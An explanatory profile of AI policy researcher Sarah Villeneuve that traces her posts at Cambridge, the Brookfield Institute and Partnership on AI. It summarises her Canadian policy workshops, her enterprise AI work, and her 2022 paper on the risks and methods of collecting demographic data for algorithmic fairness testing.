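# Sarah Villeneuve: career and work on demographic data and fairness in AI

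## Sarah Villeneuve's education, positions and field of work

Sarah Villeneuve is an AI policy researcher. Most of her published work comes from her time at Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit founded in 2016 that brings companies, academics and civil society groups together to write guidance on responsible AI. In this work, she and her co-authors ask when organisations should collect demographic data at all, and how. An organisation that wants to find out whether its AI system discriminates usually has to know the race, gender, sexuality or age of the people the system is used to assess, but collecting this data can harm them.

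### Education and first posts

Sarah Villeneuve holds a BA in Political Science and International Relations from the University of London and an MSc in Data and Society from the London School of Economics, according to *Sarah Villeneuve*, a Partnership on AI staff biography from about 2021. The biography is the fullest account of her career, but it gives no years for her degrees or later posts, so the dates have to come from grant records, bylines and team pages.

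Her earliest listed post is research assistant at the University of Cambridge, where she worked on The Whistle, a digital tool for verifying reports of human rights violations. The sociologist Ella McPherson led the project. The University of Cambridge's *'Syrian Hero Boy'* takes its title from a case that illustrates the problem behind the tool. In November 2014 millions of people watched a YouTube clip of a boy who seemed to rescue a girl under gunfire in Syria. A Norwegian film-maker, Lars Klevberg, had shot it on a film set in Malta. A human rights organisation that relies on such footage in court or in a campaign can lose its credibility at once, but fact-finders don't have time to check every clip by hand. The delay may also be unfair, because a witness with a social media profile and a known employer is easier to verify than one with few resources, and so more likely to be heard.

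The team designed The Whistle to help both witnesses and fact-finders. A mobile app would prompt witnesses, as they uploaded a report, for the details a fact-finder needs later (who, what, where, when) and explain why they matter. Many witnesses do not know that panning across the horizon for landmarks, or switching on location data, makes a video far easier to check. According to the University of Cambridge, a dashboard for fact-finders would extract the metadata, compare the report with weather records, maps and social media, and search image databases for earlier appearances of the same frames. The process kept human judgement alongside the automated indicators.

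Villeneuve was at the University of Cambridge in 2016 or later. According to the university's grant records, a British research council paid for the first stage of work on the tool in 2015–16, and a European Union grant for a consortium named ChainReact ran from 2016 to 2019. Cambridge lists her on the team for the EU-funded stage, but it is not clear which part of the tool she worked on. She also contributed to an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the IEEE, the international engineering association, as a member of its wellbeing committee and of a metrics working group.

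By January 2019 she had moved to the Brookfield Institute for Innovation + Entrepreneurship (later The Dais), a think tank at what was then Ryerson University in Toronto. The magazine Policy Options lists her as a policy analyst there. She led research on the social and political side of AI and ran the AI Futures Policy Labs, a national series of workshops for policymakers supported by the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. The Policy Options archive has two of her articles from this period. "Canada is well positioned to be an AI superstar" appeared on 21 January 2019, and "Canada is an underdog in the AI race", written with Creig Lamb, followed ten weeks later. Editors often choose headlines, so the less optimistic tone of the second may not be hers.

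### Titles at Partnership on AI

By about 2021, Villeneuve was Program Lead at PAI for two linked efforts: ABOUT ML, a project on documenting machine learning systems, and Fairness, Transparency, and Accountability, the organisation's fairness programme. Christine Custis headed both. McKane Andrus, Villeneuve's co-author on a paper about the risks of collecting demographic data, was a senior research associate at PAI. In October 2022, Villeneuve summarised that paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Villeneuve, 2022). Her byline still listed her as a Program Lead working on fairness, but did not mention ABOUT ML.

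Villeneuve's last confirmed title is Head of Strategic Initiatives, Programs and Research, according to a May 2026 copy of Partnership on AI's *Our Team* page. Two other people on that page have Strategic Initiatives in their titles. One of them, Albert Tanjaya, is the associate for fairness, so the fairness work seems to have moved into Strategic Initiatives.

The page's text is probably older than the copy, because its list of directors lacks Christina Colclough, Helen King and Roslyn Docktor. Partnership on AI welcomed them as new board members in a press release listed under August 2025 in its announcements archive, *Workstream*. So the title may describe only Villeneuve's position in the first half of 2025.

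In July 2025, Partnership on AI (PAI) advertised a new post, *Head of Corporate Governance, Risk, and Responsible Practice*. The person hired would run a programme on what companies tell investors about AI and take over the Enterprise AI programme "over time". Villeneuve was involved in the enterprise work, and PAI's 2025 report on companies adopting AI gave her email address for anyone interested in the follow-up. The advertisement doesn't establish that she left, since an organisation can give a programme to a new colleague while the previous one stays. PAI's current *Enterprise AI* page lists an outside steering committee but no staff lead, so her present position is unclear.

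According to her Partnership on AI biography, by about 2021 she had spoken at the Media Ethics Conference, an Open Government Partnership global summit and a Canadian-British symposium on AI ethics. The biography also mentions features in Fast Company and the Globe and Mail. She has appeared on two lists, 100 Brilliant Women to follow in AI Ethics and 30 Women Advancing AI in Canada. She does not appear to have commented publicly on wider AI risks, such as people losing control of advanced systems.

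### Who pays for PAI, and what its fairness programme did

Nearly all her later work carries PAI's name. Representatives of technology companies, civil society organisations and universities founded PAI, and its first funding came from multi-year grants by Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. It now has more than a hundred partners. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists among them OpenAI, JPMorganChase, the American Civil Liberties Union, UNICEF and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which published Villeneuve's summary.

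In 2025, companies supplied 53% of PAI's revenue and philanthropy 47%. The MacArthur Foundation, for instance, gave $800,000 in 2020 for two and a half years of general running costs. In May 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled fund of philanthropies. About 79% of spending goes on programmes, research and policy.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) has rules meant to keep the companies that provide half of this money from steering the work. It treats primary corporate funding as general support, which a donor cannot tie to a particular project. Its bylaws require as many directors from nonprofits as from companies. The board approves the overall research strategy, but PAI bars directors from deciding the substance or outcome of individual projects.

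These are sensible protections against a company buying a particular finding. They do less to limit general dependence on corporate money, because every for-profit partner contributes yearly and losing several would affect PAI's finances. One of Villeneuve's later studies concerns a privacy method at Apple. Apple was among PAI's first funders, and its representative, Jerremy Holland, is listed as board chair on the team page that gives Villeneuve's last title. These ties do not show that Apple influenced the study, but they are a reason to look closely at what it tested and who supplied the information.

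The fairness programme she joined covered more than demographic data. According to Partnership on AI's *Fairness, Transparency, and Accountability*, staff in 2020 studied bias in the tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, how to explain an AI system's output to different audiences, and how to build more inclusive AI teams. They also examined the difficulties organisations face when using demographic data to measure bias. The work on demographic data became a separate workstream, alongside others on criminal justice and on fairness and the law.

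ABOUT ML, which ran alongside, was based on the premise that outsiders cannot judge a machine learning system unless its makers document what they did, from choosing the data to deploying the system. PAI gathered researchers, companies, civil society groups and members of the public to draft guidelines for this documentation, then worked on resources to help organisations apply them. The connection with fairness is reasonably direct, since readers of the documentation would want to know, among other things, how a system performs for different groups.

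By October 2026, Partnership on AI no longer had a separate heading for fairness on its research menu, which listed work on human connection, labour, safety, enterprise, public policy and philanthropy, and a European committee. However, the organisation counted new guidelines on demographic data among its main publications of 2025.

### Why a fairness test needs demographic data

An algorithmic fairness assessment tests whether an automated system treats groups of people differently in ways that harm some of them. Villeneuve cites racially biased mortgage approval algorithms and sexist hiring tools as examples of what can go wrong. The most basic form of assessment is disaggregated evaluation, which reports a system's results separately for each group instead of as one average.

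An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a system screens loan applications from 1,000 people. Group A has 900 members, and the system gets 5% of them wrong, or 45 errors. Group B has 100 members, and the system gets 40% of them wrong, or 40 errors. The overall error rate is 8.5% (85 errors in 1,000 decisions). A manager who saw only this figure might find it acceptable, even though the error rate for group B is eight times the rate for group A.

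The arithmetic behind this is a weighted average. Each group's error rate counts in proportion to the group's size:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%

The smaller the group, the less its errors affect the total, so a change can improve the average while making results worse for the minority. If the developers adjust the system so that group A's rate falls to 4% and group B's rises to 45%, group A has 36 errors and group B has 45. The total drops from 85 to 81, so the new version looks better than the old one.

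To catch this, the tester has to sort the errors by group, so she needs to know which group each of the 1,000 people belongs to. If the file of applications and decisions has no column for group, she can only calculate the 8.5%.

The group labels in the column also have to be correct. Somebody who guesses them might place 40 members of A in B and 40 members of B in A. If errors are as common among these people as among the rest of their true groups, the supposed group A will show 59 errors in 900, about 6.6%, and the supposed group B will show 26 in 100. The measured gap will be about 19 percentage points instead of the real 35, even though the system hasn't changed.

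Error rates are harder to estimate for small groups. If B had only ten members and the system got four of them wrong, the measured rate would still be 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 20% to nearly 70%. A company that wants to look at older women within a minority, for example, soon has samples this small, and the natural remedy is to collect data on more people.

After measuring a gap, people still have to interpret it and decide which errors count as harm, how large a difference is too large, and what to do about it. For example, wrongly refusing a loan does a different kind of damage from wrongly granting one, but a single error rate combines the two.

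Most organisations lack the demographic data they need to check their systems for discrimination. Villeneuve notes that in many fields, legal and organisational barriers make this data unavailable or unreliable, and that practitioners cannot check their systems properly without a clear idea of how to collect it responsibly. She and Andrus first ask whether, and in what circumstances, practitioners should collect it at all.

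## Her workshops with Canadian policymakers and with companies adopting AI

Before she worked on demographic data, Sarah Villeneuve spent about a year on workshops that introduced Canadian policymakers to AI. She returned to workshops at PAI, this time for organisations trying to adopt AI responsibly. Such workshops can show what the invited people worry about, but they can't establish how common a problem is or whether a proposed remedy works.

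### The AI Futures Policy Labs

In January 2018 the Brookfield Institute, the Toronto think tank where Villeneuve worked, partnered with CIFAR, a Canadian research charity. The federal government had chosen CIFAR the year before to lead its $125 million national AI strategy. Brookfield and CIFAR held five one-day labs for more than 125 people, according to the final report on the series, *Rebooting Regulation* (Barron, Boskovic and Villeneuve, 2019). About half the participants came from the public sector, and most of the rest from nonprofits, universities and companies.

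| City | Date | Participants | What the groups discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 25 June 2018 | 18 | Four invented scenarios set in 2028 |
| Edmonton | 20 September 2018 | 23 | Four existing AI tools, each paired with a 2028 scenario |
| Vancouver | 18 October 2018 | 22 | The same four tools, without the scenarios |
| Ottawa | 22 November 2018 | 28 | Three of those tools, a hiring tool and an immigration system |
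| Montreal | 5 February 2019 | about 35 | All six existing cases |

The Montreal figure is what remains of the total after subtracting the other four labs. For Ottawa, the final report gives 26 November instead.

Villeneuve wrote a summary of each lab under the title *AI Futures Policy Lab*. According to her summary of the first lab (2018), the day in Toronto began with a card game about objects from the future. For instance, cards for continued progress, shopping, a song, amusement and predictive analytics might suggest a fitting room that predicts which songs a customer wants to hear. After an introductory talk on AI, four groups each chose a scenario. The scenarios covered automated mining, a life insurer that sets premiums from fitness-tracker data, a service that predicts how a particular judge will rule, and software that scores job candidates on posture, facial expression, body temperature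 and tone of voice.

Each group first wrote down who would be affected and what would change in society, the economy, politics and other areas. It then worked backwards, listing what had to happen between 2018 and 2028 for the scenario to come true. Next it considered what government could do now, using a deck of cards that showed different styles of intervention. The groups ended the day by drafting questions that an official could ask about any new use of AI. They broadly agreed that AI would need new policies but no drastic change in how governments make policy, and that it was worth trying lighter measures first.

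After the Toronto participants asked for real uses of AI instead of hypothetical ones, the organisers tried both in Edmonton. The housing group, for example, looked at an existing tenant-screening app and then at a future in which a smart-home contractor offers a city affordable housing in exchange for residents' data. According to Villeneuve's Edmonton summary (2018), participants found it hard to write recommendations that fitted both the present tool and the future scenario. From Vancouver onwards, the groups therefore each discussed one existing tool and imagined its future themselves.

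Villeneuve's Montreal summary (2019) describes the final version of the day. After the card game and a talk by a scientist from the company Element AI, groups of about five spent an hour on their case. They wrote on sticky notes who stood to gain or lose, first alone and then together. The afternoon had talks on civil society and on existing AI policy, with a discussion of 2028 between them. The groups then had an hour to set goals, pick the most important one and propose policies to reach it. Finally the organisers reshuffled everyone so that each new group had one person from each case.

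### What the participants read and proposed

The six cases were all current when the labs took place:

- Naborly, an app that gave prospective tenants a risk score based on income, credit rating, criminal record and rental history
- ROSS Intelligence, a search tool for lawyers
- Nestor, software that watched students through their webcams and alerted them when their attention dropped
- InnerEye, a Microsoft research project that marked tumours on medical scans
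- Ideal, which graded job applicants from A to D
- a federal system that sorted immigration applications into simple and complex ones

The organisers did not expect participants to know anything about AI beforehand, so the written case descriptions probably had considerable influence. Some read like product literature. The Naborly description stated that the app removed discrimination caused by landlords' biases about class or race, but credit ratings and criminal records can also reflect past discrimination. According to the InnerEye description, the tool should perform as well as a leading expert every time because experts had marked up its training images, which does not follow. Microsoft Canada hosted one of the labs, though there is no indication that it wrote this description. The immigration case was more critical because the organisers had adapted it from *Bots at the Gate*, a human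 rights analysis from the University of Toronto.

Participants questioned what they read. According to Villeneuve's Vancouver summary (2018), the housing group there repeated the point about landlords' biases but added that people without a paper trail would struggle to get a low risk score. The Montreal group went further and said that systemic bias in the historical data could lead to marginalised people being routinely marked as risky tenants.

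The hiring case raised the problem that Villeneuve would later study. The case description presented Ideal's ability to disregard demographic data as a way to comply with Canada's employment equity programmes. The Montreal group recommended criteria for comparing the outcomes of human and automated hiring to test for bias. An employer could hide demographic data from the scoring software but would still have to collect them for that test. The Montreal summary does not discuss this need.

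Different groups also reached very different conclusions about the same tool. According to Villeneuve's Ottawa summary (2018), the education group there proposed a fund to help universities and colleges adopt Nestor, along with principles for using AI in education and a nonprofit trust to protect student data. The Montreal group wanted legislation on facial recognition and a right to privacy of thoughts and emotions, which would make Nestor difficult to use. The final report leaves out both the fund and the privacy right, so someone who read only that report would not see the disagreement.

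*Rebooting Regulation* sorts the participants' proposals under seven headings: the future of work, competition, consumer protection, data governance, public education, public consultation and responsible innovation, followed by a separate set on regulation and legislation. (The report counts seven categories, but lists eight.) Several proposals were quite specific:

- Organisations should have to disclose their use of AI tools, and AI-powered services should be opt-in.
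- People who believe a system has assessed them wrongly should have a robust way to appeal.
- The public should be able to complain about algorithms that lack an evidence base, and the company concerned should be able to respond.
- Civic data trusts, bodies that manage data on the public's behalf, should govern access to the data used to train models.
- The government should set up a Department of Digital Policy and an Office of the Chief Algorithmic Intelligence Auditor.
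- Legislators should limit how far automated systems can influence legal decisions.

These were the participants' views, and the report states that they do not represent those of CIFAR or the Brookfield Institute. Participants developed the proposals in a single afternoon, without estimating costs or doing legal analysis. The proposals are best read as options that informed people found attractive in 2018 and early 2019.

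Barron and colleagues' own recommendations were much more modest and, despite the report's title, mostly concerned education and discussion. They wanted more AI training for public servants, more sharing of what other governments had tried, and more events connecting officials with technical experts and with people from different backgrounds. Many participants had not even known about the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main data protection law.

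Barron and colleagues judged the labs a success because participants said so and the proposals showed a better understanding of AI. Without a test before and after, it is hard to tell how much anyone learned. One participant used the materials to run her own session for colleagues at the Government of Alberta, which is better evidence that people found the format useful. CIFAR also turned the labs into an online toolkit and, in February 2020, held a health lab for 21 people with British Columbia's Ministry of Health, according to its *AI Futures Policy Labs*. CIFAR announced that it would close the project on 30 April 2024 and remove the materials from its website.

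### Was Canada ahead or behind?

Villeneuve's two Policy Options articles from the same period concern Canada's economic prospects. In one, which she wrote alone in January 2019, she argued that years of public funding had given Canada an impressive base of AI talent and research, and that the country could build on this if it did three things. Canadian companies had to find practical uses for AI and plan for the skilled staff they would need. The country should write national guidelines on responsible AI, supported by a public service that could investigate high-risk applications and publish its findings. It should also talk to citizens about the value of their data, because companies needed representative data while people increasingly distrusted how companies used it.

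*Canada is an underdog in the AI race*, which Villeneuve wrote with Creig Lamb for Policy Options in April 2019, is mainly about how little Canada's strength in AI research has affected business. It cites a Deloitte study in which only 16% of Canadian firms used AI, the same share as in 2014. In a McKinsey study, 89% of Canadian executives expected AI to create substantial value for their company in the near term, but only 34% had a corporate strategy for it. Villeneuve and Lamb feared a repeat of what had happened with information technology, where real investment fell by 1% a year in Canada between the 2008–09 recession and 2014 while growing by 2.9% a year in the United States. They recommended investing in data, redesigned workflows and a wider range of staff, including people who could translate between engineers and managers.

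The two articles are consistent, since a country can be strong in research and slow to use the results, and the January article already says that Canada had barely begun to exploit its potential. But they differ in tone, and not only in their headlines, because the text of the April article also puts Canada "at the back of the pack". Ethics makes up a third of the January argument, while the April article covers it only in a remark about dealing with unintended consequences.

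The April argument is weaker where it infers lost opportunity from low adoption. Villeneuve and Lamb report that many firms were unsure what AI would bring them, and waiting may have been sensible for some of those firms. A survey of how many firms use AI can't show whether the rest are too cautious or are using good judgement. Villeneuve returned to the subject a month later in *Boosting Competitiveness of Canadian Businesses* (Villeneuve, 2019), which also found Canadian firms behind their global peers.

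These figures are now out of date. By 2025, Stanford's AI Index put the share of organisations using AI at 78%, a figure cited in Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) that is not specific to Canada. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025 before becoming law, and the country still had no comprehensive AI law earlier in 2026, according to Osler's *Finding the balance* (2026). The government released a new strategy, AI for All, in June 2026. In *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, Stevenson and da Mota argue that the priority should now be to coordinate existing rules.

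### PAI's workshops on enterprise AI

At Partnership on AI (PAI), Villeneuve returned to how businesses adopt AI, with more attention to the effects on employees, users and customers. PAI held two workshops with over 20 organisations, including businesses, model providers, civil society groups and academic institutions. The resulting report, *Responsibly Navigating the Enterprise AI Landscape*, by Villeneuve and Albert Tanjaya, came out in April 2025. It describes three areas in which participants saw difficulties: whether a company is ready to adopt AI responsibly, how it evaluates and monitors systems and complies with the rules, and how companies along the supply chain can trust and work with one another.

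Suppose a bank buys a hiring tool from a software company, which built it on another company's model. The bank decides how to use the tool but may not know how the developer tested the model, and the developer may not know that it is used to screen job applicants. If the tool works badly for older applicants, none of the three companies has enough information to notice.

Participants named four areas for further work: agreement on terms and knowledge, structures for governing AI inside a company, guidelines for adopting and implementing it, and frameworks for measuring and monitoring it.

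PAI has since said the report found that many companies are motivated to adopt AI responsibly but often lack the internal processes and tools. The workshops are weak evidence that many companies are motivated, because those that send someone to a workshop on responsible adoption are likely to be more motivated than those that don't. The evidence that companies lack processes and tools is more convincing, because participants had little reason to invent gaps in their own procedures, but about 20 organisations are too few to show how widespread those gaps are.

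Salesforce, which sells AI software to businesses, sponsored the workshops, and Partnership on AI (PAI) also calls it a co-host. PAI requires its main corporate funding to be general support, but that rule offers less reassurance here because this money paid for particular events. There is no evidence that Salesforce changed the findings, though a sponsor can still influence the choice of topic and guests. Salesforce stands to benefit from the view that businesses need guidance on adopting AI well rather than reasons to adopt less of it.

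The company also joined the Enterprise AI Steering Committee, which PAI set up to continue the work. The first 11 members included people from Intuit, Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase and Adobe, and from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Institute for the Future of Work. A later list, Partnership on AI's *Enterprise AI Steering Committee*, has 15 members, including Google, Microsoft and TikTok. Neither list includes a trade union, even though effects on employees were one of the reasons for the project.

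Partnership on AI (PAI) published a draft Corporate AI Risk Assessment Framework in May 2026 and asked for public feedback. PAI says the framework gives companies a structured way to identify risks in their operations, products and suppliers, and to decide which to deal with first. In July 2026, PAI published draft recommendations on what companies should tell investors about AI, using existing reporting standards. The recommendations draw on broader evidence than the workshops, since PAI had examined the disclosures of 50 of the world's largest companies and found large gaps in quality and consistency. Those findings may not apply to smaller firms, and disclosures include only what a company chooses to report.

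PAI does not name Villeneuve in its announcement of the committee or its description of the current programme, so there is no good basis for crediting her with the later drafts.

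## The 2022 paper on the risks of collecting demographic data

In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, McKane Andrus and Villeneuve discuss whether to collect demographic data at all. They contributed equally to the paper, which came out in June 2022 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It grew out of *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences*, a 2021 Partnership on AI white paper that they had also led and written.

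### The argument

"Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness" points out that fairness tests need demographic data, which most organisations don't have, and that collecting it can harm the people it describes. Most methods of measuring fairness don't account for this harm, because they assume that enough data and a good enough metric will solve discrimination.

The evidence that organisations lack the data comes mainly from an earlier PAI study, which Villeneuve did not co-write. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations, most of them technology companies. Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had age and gender, but few interviewees outside employment, healthcare and some financial services had data on race. One interviewee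 at a social media company said that people asked "Where's race?" whenever her team did an assessment. The study is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common they are, because the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and about 80% of the interviewees worked in the United States.

An organisation can't solve the problem by leaving race and gender out of its system, because other variables can stand in for them. For example, a record of pregnancy usually reveals a person's gender, and a combination of postcode, income and family status can strongly suggest their race.

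Andrus and Villeneuve want organisations to confront the risks before and during collection, but they say they do not oppose all use of demographic data. They advise against collecting it when the main harm comes from using the system at all. The white paper's example is software that scores defendants to help decide who stays in jail before trial. Most of the debate has been about whether the scores are biased, which distracts from whether a court should detain anyone based on a statistical correlation.

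### Three ways to obtain the data

An organisation can ask people which group they belong to (self-identification), have someone else label them (ascription), or have a model guess (inference). Andrus and Villeneuve compare the three roughly as follows:

| | Self-identification | Ascription | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Least risk, because the person takes part and knows about it | The person has no say and may never find out | The person has no say and may never find out |
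| Accuracy | Probably the highest | Much lower, and a photo can't show traits such as sexuality | The lowest if used alone |
| Completeness | Often poor, because many people decline to answer | Good | Good, even for very large datasets |
| Cost | Explaining the purpose, plus legal and reputational risk | High for large datasets, because labellers need paying | Low |

In many fields, the law forbids companies to ask people about sensitive traits but does not forbid using those traits to test for discrimination. This pushes companies towards guessing the traits, which is the least accurate method and gives people no say.

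Accuracy also depends on what the test is for. Suppose a home-rental site wants to know whether hosts turn down Black guests more often. Hosts react to a photo and a name, so the test should use the race they perceive. A guest who ticks "multiracial" on a form may look Black to most hosts, and a test that relied on the form would miss some of the discrimination against him. Airbnb used perceived race in its own study for this reason. Labels from other people work better here, even though they would be a poor record of how guests see themselves.

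### Guessing race from a surname and a postcode

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) is a common way to infer race in the United States. Employees of American financial institutions told Andrus and colleagues that they use it for products where they can't collect race data directly. For mortgages, however, the law requires lenders to record applicants' race.

BISG starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has a given surname, then adjusts it for where the person lives. Suppose that 70% of people with a certain surname are white and 30% are Black, ignoring other groups for simplicity. The person's postcode is home to 1 in every 100,000 white Americans and 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans. The method multiplies the figures for each group:

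White: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

Black: 0.3 × 4 = 1.2

Dividing each result by their sum, 1.9, gives a 37% chance that the person is white and a 63% chance that they are Black. Based on the surname alone, the person was more likely to be white. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group, which is only roughly true.

If a bank labelled everyone with this surname and postcode as Black, it would be wrong about 37% of them. Mislabelling can make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. The bank can reduce the problem by keeping the probabilities instead of turning them into labels, but its estimate will still depend on how well the assumption holds.

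BISG can't produce a category that is missing from its inputs. It uses US census data on each group's share of each surname and on where the group's members live. Its possible categories are therefore white, Black, Hispanic, Asian American and Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native, and multiracial. (Andrus and Villeneuve refer to six categories but leave Hispanic off their list.) The white paper mentions the Hmong, whose severe disadvantage is hidden by the Asian American category. A lender could treat Asian Americans well on average while refusing most Hmong applicants, and BISG would not reveal it.

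### Risks to individuals

Andrus and Villeneuve describe six risks, three to individuals and three to communities. Their conceptual paper draws on reported cases and other people's research, and does not measure how often the harms occur. The cases show that sensitive data can cause these harms, but not how likely the harms are when a company runs a fairness test.

One risk is to privacy, because data collected to find discrimination can also help someone discriminate. In the United States, people without legal immigration status can face detention and deportation. Even if a company never records that status, others may be able to infer it from country of birth, language and contact lists, and government agencies increasingly request data from companies. Removing names offers limited protection, and members of small groups are the easiest to re-identify because few other people in the dataset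 share their traits.

Another risk is miscategorisation. A system may put a person in the wrong category, or it may have no right category for them. Many facial recognition datasets, for example, sort everyone into male or female by appearance, so a non-binary person can't be labelled correctly. Andrus and Villeneuve are concerned about the distress of being misdescribed, as well as the discrimination that can follow. Miscategorisation also weakens fairness tests, since nobody can measure how a system treats a group that is not in the data.

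The remaining risk to individuals is that their data will be used in ways they didn't agree to. In 2019 the US government developed PATTERN, a tool that estimates how likely a federal prisoner is to reoffend, to help choose rehabilitation programmes. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was instructed to use it in deciding who could move to home confinement during the pandemic. The data behind PATTERN, which included demographic data, was not meant for this use.

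Andrus and Villeneuve want organisations to agree with people on what their data is for and who will see it, report back on how it was used, and ask whether they still consent. They don't think longer privacy notices would help, because people don't read them. Their standard is demanding but reasonable for data that people provide only so that someone can check for discrimination.

### Risks to communities

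Some harms also affect people who never gave any data. Andrus and Villeneuve argue that collecting data to improve fairness can help justify wider surveillance, especially of poor and minority communities, which already face intrusive data collection in the name of better services. People also share less when they feel watched. For example, after users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had passed their HIV status to analytics firms, far fewer of them disclosed it on the app. Researchers can sometimes find unequal treatment through interviews and small studies, without a large database.

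A second danger to communities is that the data misrepresents them, even if every label is correct. Tools that predict reoffending usually count anyone the police have arrested and charged as a criminal. Suppose people in two neighbourhoods break the law equally often, but the police patrol one twice as heavily and make twice as many arrests there. The data will make that neighbourhood's residents look twice as criminal. If most of them are Black, an analyst may attribute the difference to race when policing caused it.

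Finally, an organisation that holds the data has a lot of control over what counts as unfair. The paper's example is "actuarial fairness", the principle that people should pay according to their own risk. Insurers used statistics about groups to defend charging people more for traits they can't change, which might previously have counted as discrimination. A technology company can do something similar with a mathematical definition of fairness. It might require its hiring software to accept the same share of qualified applicants from every group, adjust the software until it passes, and advertise it as fair. The test would not show why fewer people from one group apply, or who decided what "qualified" means.

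This last point is the paper's most important contribution, because a company that kept the data perfectly secure and used it only for the purpose people had agreed to would still be judging itself by a standard it chose.

### Encryption and shared control

Andrus and Villeneuve consider two kinds of remedy. The first keeps companies from learning any individual's traits. For instance, a company can replace exact ages with ten-year bands and merge other details until each combination describes at least a set number of people (k-anonymity), or add random noise to the results (differential privacy).

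It can also compute on data that nobody sees in full. In a simple version, everyone in group B has a secret value of 1 and everyone else has 0. Each person's phone splits the value into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, say 738 and −737, and sends them to two separate organisations. Each organisation adds up the numbers it receives. The sum of the two totals is the size of group B, but neither organisation learns who is in it unless they combine their individual records.

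Anonymisation can distort the results, and small groups are likely to be affected most because their details are the first to disappear. More fundamentally, all these methods protect a person's identity without letting her object to the category she is in, the purpose of the test, or the definition of fairness.

The other remedy is participatory data governance, which gives people that kind of control. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and manage it together for their mutual benefit. In a data trust, an independent trustee looks after the pooled data and decides who may use it and for what. Members could help choose the categories and decide which tests a company should run. Some Indigenous tribes in the United States already collect their own data and have rejected outside definitions of membership, such as "blood quantum", which is based on a person's share of Indigenous ancestry.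 A trust could also use encryption, so organisations can combine the two remedies.

Trusts and cooperatives also have problems. Poorer people may feel pressure to give up their data for money, and members' data can expose non-members who resemble them. Most importantly, a company has little reason to work with a trust if it can avoid testing. Andrus and Villeneuve accept that persuading companies to work with trusts will probably take outside pressure, such as enforcement of discrimination and privacy law, and support from inside companies.

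The paper does not address two further difficulties. Volunteers may differ from the rest of their group, so a test on their data could mismeasure the real gap. Members of a group also often disagree about categories and fairness, so somebody still has to decide whose view counts. In her summary of the paper, Villeneuve wrote that both kinds of remedy needed more research into whether they were feasible, and that PAI was working on pilots with some of its partners.

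### The case for collecting

The paper itself contains a strong argument for collecting demographic data. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but many state and local authorities left it out. The missing data largely hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were until collection and inference improved. During an epidemic, taking several months to settle questions about categories and governance could lead to deaths.

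Andrus and colleagues also give the example of a healthcare organisation whose model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for people who spoke English as a second language. Staff found that part of the problem was a lack of Spanish-language information about the infection. Deleting the language field to avoid discriminating would have made this harder to discover.

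Partnership on AI's white paper gave this side of the argument more weight. It covered the "social risks of non-use" in their own section, before the risks of use, and called the decision a choice between the two. The 2022 paper keeps most of this material but moves it into the background, and gives the risks of collecting two full sections. This is a loss, because discrimination that nobody measures may never come to light, while a data leak makes the news. Users noticed when Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas, and they complained publicly, but a loan applicant who is wrongly refused can't see that the same thing keeps happening to people like her.

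The paper's examples of harm also differ from the practice it examines, because none involve data collected to test for discrimination. Officials put PATTERN, a prediction tool, to a new use, Grindr passed on details from dating profiles, and insurers used group statistics to set prices. A fairness test can be much more limited, such as a single survey of volunteers whose answers the company later deletes. The interviews give more reason for concern, because a few practitioners told Andrus and colleagues that they were not confident their own companies would avoid using such data for other purposes.

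Companies may use a list of risks as an excuse not to collect demographic data. Many already prefer not to look for discrimination, because finding it without a plan to fix it could expose them to lawsuits. Andrus and colleagues still do not recommend simply lowering the barriers to collection. They advise organisations to first set a clear goal for their fairness work and plan how the relevant teams will achieve it. This advice is easier to apply than the six risks, because the paper gives no method for weighing them against one another or against the consequences of doing nothing.

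### What the law now allows

In their 2022 paper, Andrus and Villeneuve took the General Data Protection Regulation to mean that companies could in effect collect data on race, religion or sexuality only with people's meaningful consent. Article 10(5) of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, created another route by letting developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI.

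The EU's data protection authorities had asked in January 2026 for such processing to remain strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. The final agreement restored that standard, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports. An organisation that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough for the task.
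- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the organisation applies up-to-date security and privacy measures.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

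These conditions address much of the risk to privacy and of misuse, but they don't give people a say in the categories or in what counts as unfair. The ban on access by other parties could also hinder data trusts, because a company relying on Article 4a could not pass the data to an outside trustee. The trustee would probably have to get people's consent instead.

Article 4a has been in force since 27 July 2026, the date IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* gives for the whole amendment. For most AI systems, it only grants permission and explicitly creates no duty to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have such a duty, but the European Union postponed it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, companies have a clearer right to collect the data but little added pressure to do so.

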